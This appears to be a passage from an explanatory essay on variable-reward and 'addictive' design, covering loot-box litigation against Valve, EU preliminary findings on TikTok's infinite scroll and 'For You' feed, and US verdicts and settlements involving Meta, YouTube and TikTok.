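The allegations against Valve are unproven. Adlin (2026) reported in *Gamers Fight To Keep Valve 'Loot Box' Gambling Claims Alive* that players in a separate case in Washington state were still urging a judge in July not to dismiss their claims. Valve compares its boxes to packs of baseball cards.

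### Feeds

Each swipe on a social-media feed brings a video that may be better or worse than the last, so a feed also offers variable rewards. But unlike a slot machine, a feed can teach people something, and the program that selects its videos learns from what they do.

Suppose that a feed starts by drawing equally on ten topics. The topic of the next video then has an average surprisal of 3.32 bits. If the program learns to show one topic 70% of the time and the other nine equally often, the average falls to 1.83 bits. The videos are still new, but their topics are easier to predict, so the feed has moved from something like a noisy television towards a dark room.

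The European Commission has made separate preliminary findings about these two features of TikTok under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Commission found that infinite scroll "rewards" users with new content and could push them into "autopilot mode". The Commission suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time and add effective screen-time breaks, according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*. On 6 November it made its preliminary finding on the personalised "For You" feed. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which interacting with one type of content brings more of it. The Commission considers this harmful when the subject is, for example,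 sadness or body image.

Neither set of findings is final. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false" and the November ones "fundamentally inaccurate". It can respond before the Commission decides, according to Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. A fine could reach 6% of TikTok's annual revenue. In July the Commission also told Meta to change the "addictive design" of Facebook and Instagram.

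American cases have gone further. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). The jury decided only what had happened to one person, so the verdict settles less about psychology than the size of the award suggests.

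Meta settled with nearly every US state in August. *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026) reports the amount as $17.1 billion, and The Korea Times reports it as up to $18 billion. TikTok agreed in September to pay Alabama at least $100 million and to limit teenagers' time on the app. A settlement ends a dispute without a court deciding whether the claims were true, and Meta denies that it designed its platforms to addict young people.

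One of the Commission's November proposals is that TikTok stop using viewing time to choose videos and rely more on what users say they want, according to Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026). Viewing time is a proxy for enjoyment, as confidence was a proxy for correct answers in the language models. A video counts as a success even if somebody keeps watching because it upsets them or because they haven't got round to stopping. If TikTok made the change, researchers could compare viewing time and reported satisfaction before and after it to estimate how much of the viewing people had wanted.
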